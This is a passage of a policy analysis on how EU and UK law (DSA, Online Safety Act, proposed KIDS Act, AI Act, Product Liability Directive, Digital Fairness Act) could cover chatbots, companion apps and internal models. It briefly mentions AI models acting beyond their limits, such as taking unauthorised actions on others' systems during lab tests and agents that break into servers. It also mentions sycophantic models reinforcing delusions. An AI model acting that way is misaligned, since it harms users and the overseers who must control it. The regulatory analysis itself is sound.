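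Character.AI would still not be covered unless lawmakers also lowered the threshold of 45 million users. If a quarter of its 20 million monthly users lived in the EU, the threshold for chatbots would have to fall to 5 million. Alternatively, lawmakers could require every companion chatbot to pass a short risk assessment before launch, while reserving the yearly audit for the largest services. That would suit intrinsic risks better than a threshold based on user numbers alone.

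New legislation could also impose the DSA's duties on chatbot providers without giving them a host's protection from liability. Bassini and Palumbo, writing in Verfassungsblog, discuss an arrangement in which providers would accept the duties in exchange for the protection. They defend the protection because it would spare providers strict liability for what a "black box" writes, and they expect it to help smaller companies in particular. One reason to withhold it is that providers can test, retrain or replace their models, while the people harmed by them cannot.

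Vermeulen and Lemoine see less need for an amendment, because they think ChatGPT's designation confirms that the DSA can cover services that did not exist when lawmakers drafted it. That is a good argument for a chatbot with web search and 159 million users, but it doesn't carry over to a companion app that has neither. The Commission may also hesitate to propose an amendment. In April 2026 it reviewed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, and declined to add generative AI to the services it covers. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, reports that many respondents wanted AI included, but the Commission thought it too early for broad amendments.

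Neither version of the amendment would apply to a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro that a criminal runs on a rented server, or to an agent in a closed test, because no company offers either one to the public as a service.

### What the United Kingdom's extension covers

The United Kingdom began extending its platform law to chatbots in 2026. Its Online Safety Act covers search services and services where users share content (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). This leaves much the same gap as the DSA. Ofcom, the regulator, said during the Grok scandal that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

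In February 2026 the British government promised to make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content, using a crime bill already before Parliament. It later announced duties to protect children, including compulsory breaks for chatbot users under 18, according to MLex's *UK child-safety plans include mandatory AI chatbot breaks; no VPN ban*. In October, Woodhouse's overview for the House of Commons Library still listed only the two original kinds of service.

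The duties on illegal content apply however many users a service has, so the extension would cover small companion apps as well as ChatGPT. Providers must reduce the risk that people use their service for crimes such as terrorism, child sexual abuse and weapons offences. These duties would cover the worst images on Grok.com and some chatbot answers that help people carry out attacks.

The extension would do much less about mental health, because most replies that reinforce an adult's delusion are legal and the compulsory breaks are only for minors. It also would not deal with a model's abilities outside a chatbot, or with agents in a laboratory. A similar amendment would achieve more in the EU, because Article 34 of the DSA covers public security and mental well-being even when no content is illegal.

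### A separate law for children

The Commission has so far preferred writing new laws to amending the DSA. On 17 September 2026 it published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which aims to protect minors from risky digital services and AI systems. Article 14 would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access, whether or not they host content or search the web.

Zarkos (2026) explains in *Article 14 of the Proposed EU KIDS Act* that providers would have to avoid simulating personal relationships in ways likely to make minors emotionally dependent. By default, a chatbot could not use a minor's earlier conversations in later ones. Providers would also have to test for risks to minors before launch and monitor for harm afterwards. National Law Review's *EU KIDS Act* puts the maximum fine at 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

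This would affect Character.AI most, because it would have to look for such risks before launching a product that minors can access. Its buyer would have to do the testing even if it were a small company, because small companies are exempt only from the monitoring. On X, Grok could not start automatically or appear prominently for minors. But that would not protect a child whose photo an adult uploads, and Article 14 does not protect adults who become dependent on a chatbot.

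Dependency may also be hard to test for. Zarkos cites an experiment by Kim, Xie and Yang in which 284 pairs of adolescents and parents compared chatbot replies written in a more relational or a more transparent style. The adolescents rated the relational style higher for emotional closeness and trust, but the experiment measured immediate reactions, so it cannot show whether dependence follows. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, also points out that a provider must test for a harm that may emerge only over time. Tests before launch can therefore remove the most obviously risky designs, but finding the others would require monitoring after launch.

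### A wider definition of systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk determines which dangers developers must look for and, because it refers to the most advanced models, helps determine which developers must look for them. Hacker and colleagues propose separating these two functions. A systemic risk would no longer have to be specific to the most advanced models. Whether a model comes under the duties in Article 55 would depend on a separate list of criteria, such as the computation used in training, scores on capability tests, the release date or the size of the company.

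This would solve the moving target problem. A model's help with biological attacks would still count as a systemic risk after competitors had caught up, and the developer would have to keep managing that risk as long as the model met the criteria on the list. Sycophancy like GPT-4o's could count too, even though newer models are less sycophantic. If the criteria were fixed numbers, Moonshot could not avoid the duties by arguing that Kimi K3.1 Pro is less capable than the best closed models. Character.AI's own models would still fall outside the duties if the computation threshold stayed where it is.

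Hacker and colleagues would also drop the condition that a risk must have a significant impact on the "Union market". They suspect the condition comes from the AI Act's legal basis, which allows the EU to harmonise rules for its internal market, and from the Act's roots in product safety. The DSA has the same legal basis but no such condition. Dropping it would matter most for harms that are hard to express in money, such as false answers about an election. In the meantime, they suggest that guidelines could state that the market includes the fundamental rights that shape it.

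There is a reasonable case for keeping the narrow definition. A developer can count the operations used in training more easily than it can judge harm to "society as a whole", and the AI Office has few people to check those judgments. Hacker and colleagues accept that clarity, limited enforcement resources and the burden on smaller companies are good reasons to apply the duties to only a few models. They argue that lawmakers can do this without treating other models as harmless.

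That answers most of the objection, but the wider definition would still give each developer on the list more to assess, because Hacker and colleagues count large-scale discrimination, false answers and environmental damage as systemic risks. Evaluators who have to assess a model's electricity use would have less time to assess its help with pathogens. If lawmakers widen the definition, they should let the AI Office put the most serious risks first.

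### Duties for models that stay inside a company

The wider definition would leave unclear whether the Act covers risks from a model before its release. A systemic risk would still have to be one that can spread along the value chain, from the developer to its customers, and a model kept inside the company has no customers. The Act's exemption for testing would also remain.

Lawmakers could instead impose duties on the developer from when a model above the computation threshold first gets tools that could affect outside computers, or when employees start using it for real work. The developer would have to assess the risk of losing control of the model, show that its test environment is closed and keep records of what the model does. It would also have to report, within a few days, any unauthorised action the model takes on someone else's systems.

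This would probably have made a difference at OpenAI, which would have had to show that the environment was secure before resuming its tests in July. A reporting deadline alone would have helped less at Anthropic, which took months to find its January incident.

A California law signed in September 2025 sets a modest precedent by requiring the largest developers to send the authorities summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

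The main difficulty for the EU is jurisdiction. Lawmakers could impose the new duty on any developer that already sells a covered model in the EU, but one that sells nothing there would escape it. Freedom of research is a smaller obstacle, because very little academic work involves training a model above the threshold.

### More bans on particular outputs

The ban on nudification systems shows how lawmakers could add rules for other outputs. In a joint letter to the European Parliament, Eurochild (2026) asked for a ban on nudification tools and for a duty on providers of general-purpose AI to prevent sexualised output, with criminal penalties if they fail.

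Such bans can give victims their own remedy. Under the current ban, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). But the Grok case showed that these bans suit only a few recognisable outputs and do little about misalignment.

Article 112 of the AI Act already requires the Commission to review the list of banned practices every year. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine civil society organisations, argues that lawmakers ignored this procedure and rushed the nudification ban through a law meant to simplify the AI Act. The yearly review would take longer, but it would give experts time to find the gaps in a proposed ban.

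### Product liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for damage from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It covers software, including AI systems. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that come onto the market after that date.

The person making the claim must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but several rules make this easier:

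- Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, it can be enough to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

Suppose OpenAI releases another model in 2027 that is as sycophantic as the one it withdrew in 2025, and a user ends up in hospital after stopping medication on the model's advice. The user could argue that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and ask for OpenAI's test results.

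OpenAI might reply that the claim is about information, which the directive's recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, a newspaper column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A single false statement by ChatGPT looks like that column, but sycophancy is different because the complaint is about how the software responds to a particular person over many conversations.

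The directive would help much less in the other cases. Only natural persons can claim, so Hugging Face could not use it against OpenAI. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for work. If an attacker used Kimi K3.1 Pro to shut down a hospital, an injured patient would have to persuade a court that the model was defective, even though it did what the attacker asked.

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have helped people and companies obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal probably matters more for AI in hiring or lending than for the cases here, since most chatbots and coding agents are not high-risk systems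 under the AI Act.

### Why compensation does not work for catastrophes

Compensation works best if a harm happens often enough for people to notice, is small enough for the company to pay for, and can be traced to a product. Harm to a chatbot's users meets these conditions reasonably well, because the company has records of the conversations. If the company expects to pay for such harm, it has a financial reason to fix the model.

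A catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a one in 1,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic that causes €500 billion of damage, and that the developer would go bankrupt after paying €20 billion. The expected damage is €500 million, so a €100 million safeguard that removes the risk is well worth its cost. But the developer's own expected loss is only €20 million, so it would save money by leaving the safeguard out. Compulsory insurance could reduce this difference, though insurers also limit what they pay.

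Investigators might never find out which model had helped the attacker, and compensation cannot undo deaths, so such risks need duties that apply before release. Liability could still provide an early warning, because small failures sometimes have the same cause as large ones. For instance, if an agent wrongly deleted a family's photos, the family could claim under the new directive, and the court might see records that no regulator had asked for.

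### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law can also apply before anyone is hurt. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would let the Commission enforce some of the rules itself, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) notes that this power covers only infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, together home to two-thirds of the EU's population. Consumers, organisations and competitors could also sue.

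Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar rule for online platforms, but Article 10 would apply to any business with an online interface, including companion apps of any size. It is less clear whether a model's replies are part of the interface. A hidden exit button clearly would be part of it, and a message begging the user not to leave might be. A reply that agrees with a delusion is much further from an ordinary commercial practice.

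A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that adults could also switch off certain features that encourage excessive use, including "simulated relationships". In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls it a "historic mistake" to offer only an opt-out. The criticism applies particularly to companion chatbots, because someone who believes that a chatbot is conscious and loves them is unlikely to try to switch the feature off.

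The proposal also covers AI agents that make contracts for consumers. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some of them or none. If the agent's provider was paid for suggesting a contract, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation whatever the user had chosen. This would help against an agent that secretly favours a seller, but not against one that breaks into a server.

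### Who wants more rules and who wants fewer

The KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act are still proposals. The European Parliament (2025) has described minors as more vulnerable to AI companions and chatbots because their cognitive abilities are still developing. The Social Democrats in the Parliament want to go further and cover adults too, by requiring services to get users' explicit consent before activating addictive features.

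Parts of industry oppose new rules. Two European associations of games companies called the Digital Fairness Act "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", according to PocketGamer.biz's *Have your say*. The US government also objects to the EU's digital rules, which it says unfairly target American companies and restrict free speech. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports the Commission's reply that its laws apply to companies wherever they are based, and mentions a €550 million fine for the Chinese marketplace AliExpress in July.

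The EU has moved towards lighter rules in some areas. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act delayed many duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and others until August 2028. EDRi and its partners opposed the whole package. They argue that if lawmakers reopen a law before it fully applies, companies learn to lobby against any duty they dislike.

This is also a practical objection to the changes Hacker and colleagues propose. If lawmakers reopened the AI Act's definition of systemic risk to widen it, others could use the same negotiations to raise the computation threshold or add exemptions. A short separate regulation on models used inside companies would carry less of that risk, because it could leave the definition unchanged. But it would add to a set of rules that Galissaire (2026) already describes as dense in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*
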